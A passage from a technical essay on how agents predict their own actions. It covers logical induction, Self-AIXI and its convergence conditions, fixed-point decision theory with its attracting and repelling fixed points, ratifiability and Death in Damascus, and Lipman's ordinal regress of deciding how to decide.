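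With p = 1/2, this is the earlier procedure that runs once a day and outputs 1 only if its estimate is below one half, except that the estimate is now the market price of "I output 1 today". There is still no correct prediction of the output. Once the market has set the price, the output is certain, so a probability near one half is wrong.

But the prices approach one half, and another theorem in the paper implies that the share of days on which the procedure outputs 1 keeps returning to about one half. No trader can exploit the daily errors without limit, because a continuous rule can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly one half. An outside program that calculates the price and compares it with one half can still predict every output. For the contrary procedure, logical induction therefore requires only that the errors have no pattern an efficient trader can exploit, rather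 than a correct prediction each day. For a copying procedure, which outputs 1 when the price is at least one half, prices near 0 and prices near 1 can both meet this standard.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments. It considers every sequence of future actions and observations and assumes that it will choose the best action at each step. It therefore does not need to predict its own behaviour, but the search is enormous.

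Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace the search with a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ of environments and a mixture ζ of policies (rules for choosing actions). It updates ζ from its own actions. For each action a available after a history h, it calculates Q(h, a), the reward it expects if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts, in an environment that behaves as ξ predicts. It takes the action with the highest Q.

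Self-AIXI chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones using ζ, its model of its own behavior. By the agent's own estimate, each choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted it would do. ζ then learns from that choice, which improves the agent's estimates for later decisions.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, where both are calculated from ξ along the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The theorem has three conditions:

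- The true environment is one of those in ξ.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is one of those in ζ.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its expected shortfall after the worst alternative action is not much larger than after the action it takes. If it values a reward one step later at 90 per cent, the ratio must stay below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

The condition on ζ is another grain of truth problem. Catt and colleagues suggest adding the policy to the list of policies, as one can add ξ to the list of environments. Adding ξ is harmless because averaging a mixture with itself leaves it unchanged. But Self-AIXI's policy is defined by ζ, so adding it changes ζ and may change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with their oracle-based class, which contains both a suitable ζ and the resulting Self-AIXI.

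Catt and colleagues only conjecture that the off-policy condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues say that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

A simple example shows why the condition matters. In every round, an agent can go left and receive 0.5, or go right and then choose between 1 and 0. Suppose it cares only about the current round, and ζ assigns a 40 per cent probability to its choosing the 1 after going right. It values going right at 0.4, so it goes left. It would choose the 1 if it went right, since that choice needs no prediction of later actions, but it never goes right and so never gets the evidence that would correct ζ. AIXI would go right from the first round. Meulemans and colleagues confirm that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI.

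Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the condition by making the agent explore, which means picking a random action with a small probability τ. In the example with τ = 0.1, the agent then goes right in at least 5 per cent of rounds and sees itself choose the 1 in 95 per cent of those. ζ learns this, the value of going right rises to 0.95, and the agent starts going right whenever it isn't exploring. Its average reward is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.93. The remaining gap of 0.07 is due to continued exploration. Kim and Lee prove in general that this version of Self-AIXI comes within ε of the best possible reward, where ε depends on τ, as long as ξ and ζ contain a grain of truth.

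Kim and Lee also propose an agent that has no model of its environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. That reward depends on what the agent does later, so the agent is still predicting itself. They again use a reflective oracle to ensure that the true prediction is among those the agent considers.

### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from watching its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs in a framework called embedded universal predictive intelligence. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations, and the agent uses a single mixture of these hypotheses to predict both.

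An agent can then treat its own action as evidence about similar agents. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks that, whichever move it makes, the other player will make the same move with probability s. Its expected payoff is 2s if it cooperates and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s if it defects, so cooperating is better if s is above 3/4.

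The framework's prior favours such similarities because it gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one agent is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents. If the program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, a second copy adds only a few more, while an unrelated agent of the same size adds another 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

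The grain of truth problem returns here because the list of universes must include universes whose agents use that list. Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles to solve it. They also prove that an alternative predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason consistently about universes whose agents use it.

If the agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which each responds well to the actual similarities between agents.

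The word "subjective" matters because these agents can have the same problem as the earlier agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. As an agent becomes surer that it will defect, its estimate of what would happen if it cooperated depends more and more on universes in which it is a different sort of agent. Its experience does little to correct that estimate.

### What holds in finite time

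The main guarantees hold only in the limit, and most also rely on an oracle or on an unproved condition.

| Method | What happens in the limit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian players in a known repeated game | play resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium | a shared reflective oracle |
| Thompson sampling in an unknown game | each player is probably within ε of its best response | a shared reflective oracle |
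| Logical induction | no efficient trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk | no oracle, but a very slow search |
| Self-AIXI | expected reward matches AIXI's | its own policy in ζ, and the off-policy condition |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | reward within ε of the best possible | its own policy in ζ |
| Embedded agents | ε-subjective embedded equilibrium | the true universe in the mixture |

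The best finite-time result is the bound on total prediction loss, which applies to any mixture with a grain of truth. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a universe that takes 1,000 bits to describe adds at most about 1,000 bits to the agent's total loss, however long the agent runs. The bound doesn't show when the errors will occur, and one could come at an important decision. It also assumes that the agent can calculate the mixture. An ordinary program can at best approximate it, and can't compute how close the approximation is.

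Logical induction can in principle run on an ordinary computer, but no program can calculate how long to wait for a reliable price. Suppose a program could give, for every sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 1/4 of its final value. Another program could then obtain its own text, compute the price of "this program outputs 1" just after that day, and output 0 if the price is above one half and 1 otherwise. This second program halts, so its output can be proved in arithmetic, and prices converge to 1 for proved sentences and 0 for disproved ones. The price it computed must therefore be above one half if it outputs 1 and below one half if it outputs 0, which contradicts the rule it uses to choose its output.

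The conditions for good action in Kim and Lee's proof can be demanding. To compare plans, the agent needs accurate predictions about sequences of actions it rarely takes. With two actions and τ = 0.1, exploration alone gives a particular sequence of ten actions a probability of 1/20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The proof divides the agent's ordinary prediction error by this probability, so the error must be extremely small before the guarantee applies. Actual performance may be much better than the proof guarantees. Catt and colleagues tested computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

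Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, doesn't require the agent to have a complete description of the world that contains it. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, for example by specifying only that every second observation is 0. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the world contains agents too complex for the learner to model, including the learner itself. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the hypothesis allows. A vague hypothesis, however, gives a weak guarantee. "The probability that I output 1 is somewhere between 0 and 1" is true of both the copying and the contrary procedure, but an agent that knows only this has to prepare for the worst output in either case.

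## Choosing among several self-fulfilling predictions

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case called Leap. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence improves his chances. If he jumps while assigning probability p to success, his chance of success is exactly p. What should he believe?

Bob's response map is f(p) = p, the same as the copying procedure's, so every degree of belief from 0 to 1 is correct. If Bob believes p, his expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is zero at both 0 and 1, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer being certain that he will land over being certain that he will fall.

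Bob would rather land, but the methods covered so far don't take that preference into account. Grounded simulation returns the base action, proof search returns whichever output requires a proof, and different reflective oracles give different results. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that the agent's real decision is which fixed point to adopt, and that it should adopt the most effective one.

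### Fixed-point decision theory

*FixDT* (Demski 2023) turns this suggestion into a theory. The name, short for fixed-point decision theory, comes from Scott Garrabrant, and Demski credits the ideas mainly to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat.

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution. In Leap that would be too late, because Bob would already be confident or not. The agent in this theory starts instead with a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions, where b(p) is what the agent thinks the probabilities would really be if it believed p. So b is the agent's model of its response map f, and it may be wrong. An agent that thinks its beliefs have no effect on the world has a constant b.

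The agent then settles on a distribution p that meets two constraints:

- The epistemic constraint is that b(p) = p, so that the belief doesn't refute itself.
- The instrumental constraint is that no other fixed point of b has a higher expected utility, where each fixed point's own probabilities are used to calculate its utility.

If landing is worth 10 to Bob and falling is worth −10, his expected utility at p is 20p − 10, so he should be certain that he will land. The epistemic constraint comes first, so this isn't wishful thinking. If Bob thought his chance of landing was 0.3 regardless of what he believed, 0.3 would be the only fixed point of b, and he would have to believe it.

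Demski requires b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. The true response map may have a jump, as it does for the earlier procedure that outputs 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise. Demski replies that b describes how the agent forms its beliefs, and that continuity is a limit on how precisely the agent knows itself. For that procedure, the agent could use a b that falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. This b has its fixed point at one half, but the procedure outputs 0 there. The epistemic constraint therefore makes the agent agree with its own model of the world, but its prediction can still be wrong.

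Hypotheses of this kind can be averaged like ordinary ones, and they can also be incomplete. Suppose one hypothesis specifies only that rain has probability 1/5, and adjusts any distribution just enough to make this true. Another specifies only that the match will be cancelled if and only if it rains, and removes every case where only one of these happens. Demski says that the fixed points of any mixture of the two hypotheses satisfy both, so rain and cancellation each have probability 1/5.

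Demski's claim can fail. With equal weights, consider the distribution that gives 0.1 to rain without cancellation and 0.9 to dry weather without cancellation. The rain hypothesis changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the other hypothesis changes them to 0 and 1, and the average is 0.1 and 0.9 again. This fixed point violates both hypotheses, and an agent that wants the match to go ahead would choose it because it makes cancellation impossible. The claim holds if "rain and cancelled" and "dry and not cancelled" both keep some probability, so the theory needs a rule that stops the agent from setting either to zero.

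### Actions as events that follow beliefs

So far the agent has chosen only what to believe. It could then use its beliefs to choose an action in the usual way, but Demski would prefer a single decision. He proposes wiring the robot's motor to the robot's belief about the motor, so that the robot has nothing further to decide once it has chosen its probabilities. For example, the motor could turn on with whatever probability the robot assigns to that event.

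The theory then needs no separate list of actions, because any event that responds to the agent's beliefs counts as an action. Demski compares his fingers, which type what he expects them to type, to troops who go where their general expects.

This also gives the agent a way to cooperate. Suppose that in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma it believes that the other player will cooperate with the same probability p as it does, and that the two moves are otherwise independent. Its expected payoff is

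2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p,

so it chooses p = 1 and cooperates. Demski admits that this is little better than simply believing that the two players' choices are correlated. Nobody has shown that agents would learn such beliefs from experience.

People can't always choose this way. *On decision-prediction fixed points* concludes that anyone who predicts themselves well enough shouldn't have weakness of will. A commenter replied that the part of him that writes blog posts may correctly predict that the other part will stay in bed. Fixed-point decision theory assumes that the chosen belief controls the agent's actions.

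### Attracting and repelling fixed points

A designer can connect a motor to a belief in many ways. In the table, p is the robot's probability that the motor will turn on, and f(p) is the probability that it does. The last column starts at 0.8 and applies f three times.

| Motor | Response map | Fixed points | Starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | f(p) = ½ + ½∛(2p − 1) | 0, ½, 1 | 0.92, 0.97, 0.99 |
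| Copying | f(p) = p | all | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Damping | f(p) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)³ | 0, ½, 1 | 0.61, 0.51, 0.50 |

A fixed point is attracting if f moves nearby values closer to it, and repelling if f moves them further away. With the amplifying motor, 0 and 1 are attracting and one half is repelling. With the damping motor, one half is attracting and 0 and 1 are repelling. The copying motor's fixed points are neither attracting nor repelling.

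The difference matters because the robot has to learn f. It can't observe probabilities, only whether the motor turned on. Suppose it has the amplifying motor and its belief is 0.98. The motor then turns on more than 99 per cent of the time, which supports the hypotheses that were pushing the belief towards 1. But if the robot is aiming for a belief of one half and ends up at 0.51, the motor turns on 64 per cent of the time. This counts against the hypotheses that were pulling the belief back to one half, even though one half is a fixed point.

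### How a false hypothesis can hide the best option

The copying motor shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the robot gets 10 whenever the motor is on, so its best belief is 1. It has two hypotheses. The true one is b(p) = p, and the false one is b(p) = p/2. If the false one has weight w, the robot's overall belief function is

(1 − w)p + w·p/2 = (1 − w/2)p.

For any w above zero, this equals p only when p = 0. A false hypothesis therefore removes every fixed point except the worst one, even if its weight is only one in a million.

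The robot therefore believes that the motor won't turn on, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so the observation leaves their weights unchanged, and the robot makes the same choice the next day. The false hypothesis never loses weight because the robot never holds a belief for which the two hypotheses make different predictions.

The robot gets stuck less easily with the amplifying motor. If it mixes the true map with the false p/2, a fixed point above one half survives as long as w is at most 0.4. At w = 0.1 the best fixed point is about 0.92, where the true hypothesis predicts that the motor will turn on 97 per cent of the time and the false one predicts 46 per cent. The robot soon finds out which is right, and its best fixed point rises towards 1. If w starts above 0.4, however, 0 is the only fixed point and the robot is stuck again.

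Demski compares the false hypothesis to a known way of manipulating a futarchy, a proposed form of government in which prediction markets decide policy. A trader can prevent a policy's adoption by betting heavily that it would be a disaster. The bet is then cancelled and refunded, so the trader loses no money. Demski thinks that Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may be the best remedy, but he has no way to combine it with fixed-point decision theory.

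### Changing the motor or the forecast

One could design the motor to make the good outcome attracting. Demski takes this idea from active inference, a theory on which an agent's movements follow from its predictions and its predictions are biased towards success. Suppose the motor moves the robot's probability a tenth of the way towards 1 before copying it, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.9p. The only fixed point is 1. If the false hypothesis p/2 has half the weight, the robot's belief is 1/6 instead of 0. The motor then turns on a quarter of the time, three times as often as the false hypothesis predicts, so the robot can learn that the hypothesis is false.

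Demski objects that the motor now has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The more of this evaluation it does, the less the robot's beliefs matter. In the end the motor might as well choose the best action itself, which would be ordinary decision theory with the decision moved into the motor.

Another way to choose a prediction is to bias the beliefs. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts the number of bank runs each week. Its forecasts frighten customers, so about 5 per cent more runs occur than it forecasts. A forecast of zero would come true and give the best outcome, but zero is a repelling fixed point. If the reporters forecast 100 and see 105, they forecast 105 the next week and see about 110. The executives tell them to cut every forecast by 10 per cent. Starting from 100, they would then forecast 94.5, then about 89, and the runs would die out.

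This works only until viewers notice and add the 10 per cent back. The network also no longer reports what it expects, so its numbers aren't probabilities in the usual sense. Whether the bias helps depends on whether the world responds to the agent's announced numbers or to its actual beliefs.

### Is it enough to learn the attracting points?

Vanessa Kosoy commented that she didn't see what was so bad about choosing only among attracting fixed points. She sketched an agent that watches two switches, A and B. It knows that it controls one through an amplifying response and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but not which is which.

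Suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that it controls A, and its probability that A will be up is (1 + u)/2. The fixed points satisfy u = w·∛u, so u is 0 or ±w^1.5. At w = ½ the agent can choose a probability of about 0.68 that A will be up. A will then be up about 85 per cent of the time if the agent controls it and half the time if it doesn't, so the agent can learn whether it controls A. As w approaches 1, it gains full control of A. With a damping response the equation is u = w·u³, whose only solution in range is u = 0 when w is below 1. Both switches are then up half the time whichever one the agent controls, so it never learns which one that is.

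Kosoy's example shows that an agent can discover what it controls, which Demski had asked for, but not that the attracting fixed points are the good ones. In Demski's bank example, where nobody designed the customers to be easy to control, the best outcome is a repelling fixed point.

Another commenter thought that the failure to learn was harmless, because an agent also never learns what many other untried actions would do, even if one of them, such as a handstand under a full moon, would create utopia. He also proposed a way to find repelling fixed points. If an agent has tested beliefs all around a region and found that the results always push its beliefs outwards, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can search for it by reversing its usual steps.

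Demski agreed about the handstand and said he would be happier with the theory if it didn't have this difficulty. He was less convinced by the search. An agent that obeys the epistemic constraint can test only beliefs it already thinks are fixed points. In a market of hypotheses, some trader would also have to guess a repelling point exactly and have enough money to hold the price there. At the fixed point, events occur as often as the price implies, so this trader breaks even on average and eventually goes broke through bad luck. A trader who guesses an attracting point only approximately still makes a profit.

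The commenter answered that if the agent adopts a true fixed point, any hypothesis that predicts something else there will be wrong and lose weight. That is correct, but the copying robot can't adopt the true fixed point while it obeys the epistemic constraint. Suppose it broke the constraint and believed 0.8 for 20 days. The true hypothesis predicts that the motor will turn on about 16 times, and the false one predicts about eight. If it turns on 16 times, the evidence favours the true hypothesis by about 800 to 1. The robot would have to hold, as an experiment, a belief that it considers slightly wrong. That seems a minor drawback, and the experiment resembles the random exploration that solved the problem for Self-AIXI.

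### Ratifiability and deliberation in steps

Decision theorists had studied self-confirming choices long before this. In 1983 Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational agent should choose a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best to an agent that has decided on it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines this exactly. An act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least U(B|A) for every alternative B. Here U(B|A) is the expected utility of doing B, calculated with the beliefs about the world that the agent would have if it learned it was going to do A.

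Skyrms illustrates the two ways this can fail to settle a choice. A nice demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose, and if the prediction is right, it rewards the agent with 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2. The agent is certain that the demon predicts correctly, so whichever act it expects to do is worth its full reward and the other is worth nothing. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, as with the copying procedure, and ratifiability alone doesn't favour act 2, even though act 2 pays twice as much.

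A mean demon instead punishes the agent when the prediction is right, by 50 for act 1 and 100 for act 2. This is the contrary procedure, in which neither act is ratifiable because whichever one the agent expects to do, the other looks better.

In the 1980s Skyrms and others began to treat deliberation as a process. The agent calculates which act looks better, becomes somewhat more confident that it will do that act, updates its other beliefs to match and calculates again. It stops when the calculation gives it no reason to change its beliefs. Skyrms says that a rule for updating these probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts that look better than the agent's current expectation, and raises their total probability.

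With the nice demon, the result depends on where the agent starts. If the agent thinks it will do act 1 with probability q, act 1 is worth q and act 2 is worth 2(1 − q). In Skyrms's example q starts at 0.9, so the values are 0.9 and 0.2. The agent becomes more confident in act 1 and ends up with a payoff of 1. If q had started below 2/3, the agent would have ended up with a payoff of 2. At exactly 2/3 the acts are tied, but this is a repelling fixed point. Fixed-point decision theory compares all three fixed points and chooses act 2.

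Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision, and should therefore decide in an equilibrium, a state where deliberation has settled. Because there may be several equilibria, some better than others, he also requires that no other equilibrium have higher utility. This requirement is very close to Demski's instrumental constraint. But an agent that deliberates in steps can't meet the requirement just by following the steps, because it also has to know about equilibria it isn't moving towards. Fixed-point decision theory has the opposite problem, since it specifies which fixed point to choose but provides no practical way to find them all.

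### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the earlier story of the traveller and Death into decision theory in 1978. In their version, an appointment book written weeks in advance names the predicted city. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) works through the deliberation in steps.

Suppose the book is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city the traveller chooses, and that surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. Let a be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that the book says Aleppo is

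0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

Causal decision theory therefore values Aleppo at 0.9 − 0.8a and Damascus at 0.1 + 0.8a. If a is 0, Aleppo is worth 0.9 and Damascus 0.1. If a is 1, the values are reversed. They are equal only at a = ½.

An agent that became certain of whichever city looked better would switch between them forever. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, notes that the problem can send some decision theories into infinite loops. An agent that changes its mind gradually can avoid this. Suppose that at each step it adds k(0.8 − 1.6a) to a, where 0.8 − 1.6a is the difference in value. Each step then multiplies the distance between a and one half by 1 − 1.6k.

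| Step size k | Values of a, starting from 0.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46, 0.492, 0.498 | approaches ½ directly |
| 1 | 0.62, 0.43, 0.54 | swings back and forth, but approaches ½ |
| 1.25 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | never settles |

Armendt reports that deliberation that seeks the good always settles in this problem if beliefs change continuously. When beliefs change in separate steps, it settles if the steps shrink suitably over time.

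The equilibrium can differ from one half. If the journey to Aleppo is a fifth as bad as dying, Aleppo is worth 0.7 − 0.8a, and the two cities are equally good when a = 0.375.

### Whether the agent has to wait for the equilibrium

Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent must be in equilibrium when it decides. James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that an agent should use all the information readily available to it, including what it learns from its own deliberation. Armendt thinks that causal decision theory always gives the right advice for the agent's current beliefs, even if that advice later changes.

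Armendt uses this to answer an objection from Andy Egan. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. If she thinks she would hit with probability 0.8, shooting is worth 6. Once she is inclined to shoot, she suspects she has the lesion. If her probability of hitting drops to 0.2, shooting is worth −6. Egan concluded that Mary would shoot if she followed the theory, and that this would be irrational. Armendt replies that Egan applied the theory's first answer to Mary's later beliefs, and stopped there for no good reason. If Mary now expects not to shoot, she has less reason to suspect the lesion, and shooting looks good again. The two options are tied when she thinks she has an even chance of hitting.

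Armendt is right that Egan's argument stops at an arbitrary point. But his own view makes Mary's action depend on when she happens to stop thinking. He accepts this, because thinking takes time and sometimes an agent has to act.

### A belief of one half is not an action

Wolfgang Schwarz objects in his blog post *Dicing with death* that a traveller who reaches the equilibrium still has to be in one city or the other. If deliberation ends in exact indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. In another post, Schwarz distinguishes being unsure what one will do from a state of indecision that some chance mechanism then resolves. Skyrms's model requires only the uncertainty. Arntzenius admits it is odd that, on his view, decision theory evaluates a person's beliefs about their acts instead of the acts themselves.

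Armendt advises the traveller to "just pick". The two cities have equal expected utility at the equilibrium, so the traveller loses nothing by choosing either. Once he sees where deliberation will end, he doesn't need to work through the steps.

Picking doesn't make him any safer, though. The book is still right 90 per cent of the time, so he dies 90 per cent of the time, although at the equilibrium he values each city as if he had an even chance there. The online post *Death in Damascus* shows how someone could exploit this. The traveller can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. He values it at $5.50, so he buys it. If Death's predictions are almost perfect, the traveller expects to die as soon as he has picked a city, and he will sell the ticket back for a cent. A coin toss that Death couldn't foresee would really give him an even chance, but that is a new option, and some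 versions of the story remove it by having Death punish coin-tossers.

The agent must also be unable to predict how it will break ties. Suppose the traveller knows that he always breaks ties by staying put. When his credence reaches one half, he can infer that he will stay in Damascus. Aleppo then looks better, so there is no longer a tie. Skyrms proves more generally that an agent that knows it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, must be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. Against the mean demon no act is ratifiable, so an agent facing it can't know both things about itself. If the agent doesn't know how it breaks ties, it can consistently assign probability 2/3 to doing act 1, which gives both acts an expected loss of 33⅓.

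A program that randomises can meet this condition. The motor that copies the robot's belief turns a probability of one half into an action without further decision. A reflective oracle does the same when its random answer is the agent's move. In both cases the agent knows the odds but can't know the outcome before it acts.

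## The regress of deciding how to decide

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Every digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires the bettor to compute it, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to a paradox.

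Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A blind guess is worth $1, so computing the digit is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. But the bettor may not know what it will cost, and finding out also costs something. Each step of this regress can finish, unlike the runs of a program that simulates itself, but the bettor always has another question to settle first.

### How each level can change the answer

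Economists often model limited rationality by assuming that an agent uses the best decision procedure, allowing for the time and effort it takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, notes that this seems inconsistent, because an agent that can't find the best action should also have trouble finding the best procedure, or the best procedure for choosing a procedure.

In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or an amount that depends on a given 500-digit number. The second option pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 otherwise. If the agent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the second option is also worth $100 on average. If it could test the number first, it would expect to get $150 on average, since it would take the $100 if the number is prime and the $200 otherwise. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $50.

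Now suppose the test will cost either $20 or $90, with equal probability. The average cost is $55, so the agent should skip the test. But if it can first pay $5 for a manual that gives the cost, it should buy the manual. Half the time the test is cheap, and the agent runs it and keeps $130 on average. Otherwise it skips the test and expects $100. The average is $115, or $110 after paying for the manual. The agent may also be unsure how long the manual takes to read.

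### Lipman's model

An agent that can't tell whether the number is prime doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. Lipman represents this with the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea that people can regard logically impossible situations as possible. The number is prime in one state and not prime in another, although one of these states contains a hidden contradiction. Lipman models computing as ruling out states, and credits Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage with the first discussion of this approach.

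The model grows in steps:

1. D₀ is the set of actions, and S₀ is the set of states that describe what the agent is unsure of about them. A utility function gives the value of each action in each state.
2. A computation is a function that returns a word for each state, from some fixed language. Seeing the word tells the agent something about the state.
3. A procedure starts with an action or a computation. After each possible output of a computation, it specifies another action or computation, and so on. D₁ contains all the procedures that use computations on S₀, including those that act at once.
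4. The agent may be unsure about the new procedures, for example about their costs. S₁ therefore adds an entry to each state for this uncertainty. D₂ contains all the procedures that use computations on S₁, and the process repeats.

Write U(O) for the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(S) for the set of procedures that can investigate the uncertainty S. Lipman looks for a set with

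O = D(U(O)).

This fixed point is a set of options that already contains every way to resolve the uncertainty about those options. One is easy to find for an agent that either has no uncertainty or can't compute anything. Lipman wants one for agents between these extremes.

### Why computations need a limit

Suppose every function from states to words counts as a computation. Then for any subset of the states, some computation returns one word for states in the subset and another word for all other states. So there are at least as many computations, and therefore at least as many procedures, as subsets.

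Georg Cantor used the diagonal argument to prove that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. A set of three states, for example, has eight subsets. So the procedures always outnumber the states.

Lipman concludes that the states can't capture all the uncertainty about the procedures. The count alone doesn't prove this, because a single coin toss can make the values of a thousand options uncertain. The conclusion also needs Lipman's later assumption that new options always bring new uncertainty. Each new entry in the states then allows new computations, and the process never ends.

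Lipman therefore limits the number of levels whose entries a single computation can depend on. He considers the restriction mild because the limit, written here as κ, can be a very large infinite number.

### Why the finite levels are not enough

Let D_ω contain every option that appears at some finite level, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. D_ω omits some procedures, so it isn't a fixed point, though it looks like the natural one. For example, a procedure could run a computation about level 0, then one about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on. Each of these computations is available at some finite level, but no finite level has all of them, so D_ω doesn't contain the procedure.

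That procedure never acts, so one might want to exclude it. Lipman gives another that can act after only two computations. The first can return any whole number n, and the second investigates level n. No finite level contains this procedure, because n can be arbitrarily large.

The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible outputs and depends on finitely many levels, and if the number of steps is limited. Lipman accepts a limit on steps if the agent has a deadline and every computation takes some minimum time. Otherwise he finds the limit artificial, since there is usually time for one more computation. An ordinary program with a deadline seems to meet all three conditions, so the longer sequences matter mainly for more idealised agents.

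### Continuing past infinity

Lipman's levels continue through the ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers with ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω+ω and beyond. Level ω+1 adds the procedures missing from D_ω. Levels such as ω and ω+ω, which have no level immediately before them, collect all the options from the levels below.

Extending the levels only a little past ω doesn't help, because the problem returns at ω+ω with a procedure that runs computations about levels ω+1, ω+2, ω+3 and so on. Lipman needs a level that no procedure can reach by running such a sequence of computations.

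The cofinality of a level is the length of the shortest climb that stays below it but eventually passes every lower level. The climb ω+1, ω+2, ω+3, … does this for ω+ω, so the cofinality of ω+ω is ω. The first uncountable ordinal, ω₁, has a larger cofinality, because any climb of length ω through the levels below ω₁ stays beneath some level that is itself below ω₁.

Lipman compares cofinality with the number of histories a procedure can have. A history records the computations run so far and their outputs.

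- **Theorem 1.** If no level comes immediately before level α, then D_α = D(S_α) exactly when the cofinality of α is greater than κ and greater than the number of histories of any procedure in D(S_α).
- **Theorem 2.** If the language has m words, no procedure has more than 1 + m + m² + … histories, because each computation has at most m outputs.
- **Corollary.** Some level α has D_α = D(S_α), because there are levels with arbitrarily large cofinality.

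For example, if the words are finite texts in an ordinary alphabet, the sum in Theorem 2 is countable. If κ is countable too, ω₁ is a fixed point. Later levels add no options, so they add no uncertainty.

Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, because that uncertainty enters the states only after the procedure has appeared, and the procedure's own computations all come from earlier levels. A different procedure can investigate this uncertainty, just as a longer proof search can predict what AntiBot will do even though AntiBot's own search can't.

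### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists study a similar hierarchy. A player has beliefs about the world, about the other player's beliefs, about the other player's beliefs about the first player's beliefs, and so on. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that this hierarchy closes after all the finite levels, which already determine any further beliefs.

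Lipman traces the difference to continuity. Suppose a player wants to know the probability that the other player is optimistic at every level. The probability of optimism at the first n levels cannot rise as n grows, and its limit is the probability of optimism at every level. The beliefs at the finite levels therefore determine the answer.

The values of procedures don't have to behave like this. Suppose computing is free, and change the endless procedure described above so that after n steps it takes an action worth $10. As n grows, the changed procedure follows the endless one for longer but is still worth $10, while the endless procedure is worth nothing because it never acts. Lipman could have assumed that the agent's perceptions are continuous, but he saw no good reason to.

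Later work supports this explanation. In *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, Meier considers probabilities that need not have this limit property. He proves that a universal space, into which every model of the players' beliefs fits, exists if a fixed infinite number limits how many events can be combined into one. That number plays a role similar to κ's.

If players simply know or don't know each fact, the hierarchy may not close. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that no universal space exists in this case, because describing what players know about each other's knowledge can require levels indexed by arbitrarily high ordinals.

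### What the agent has to do

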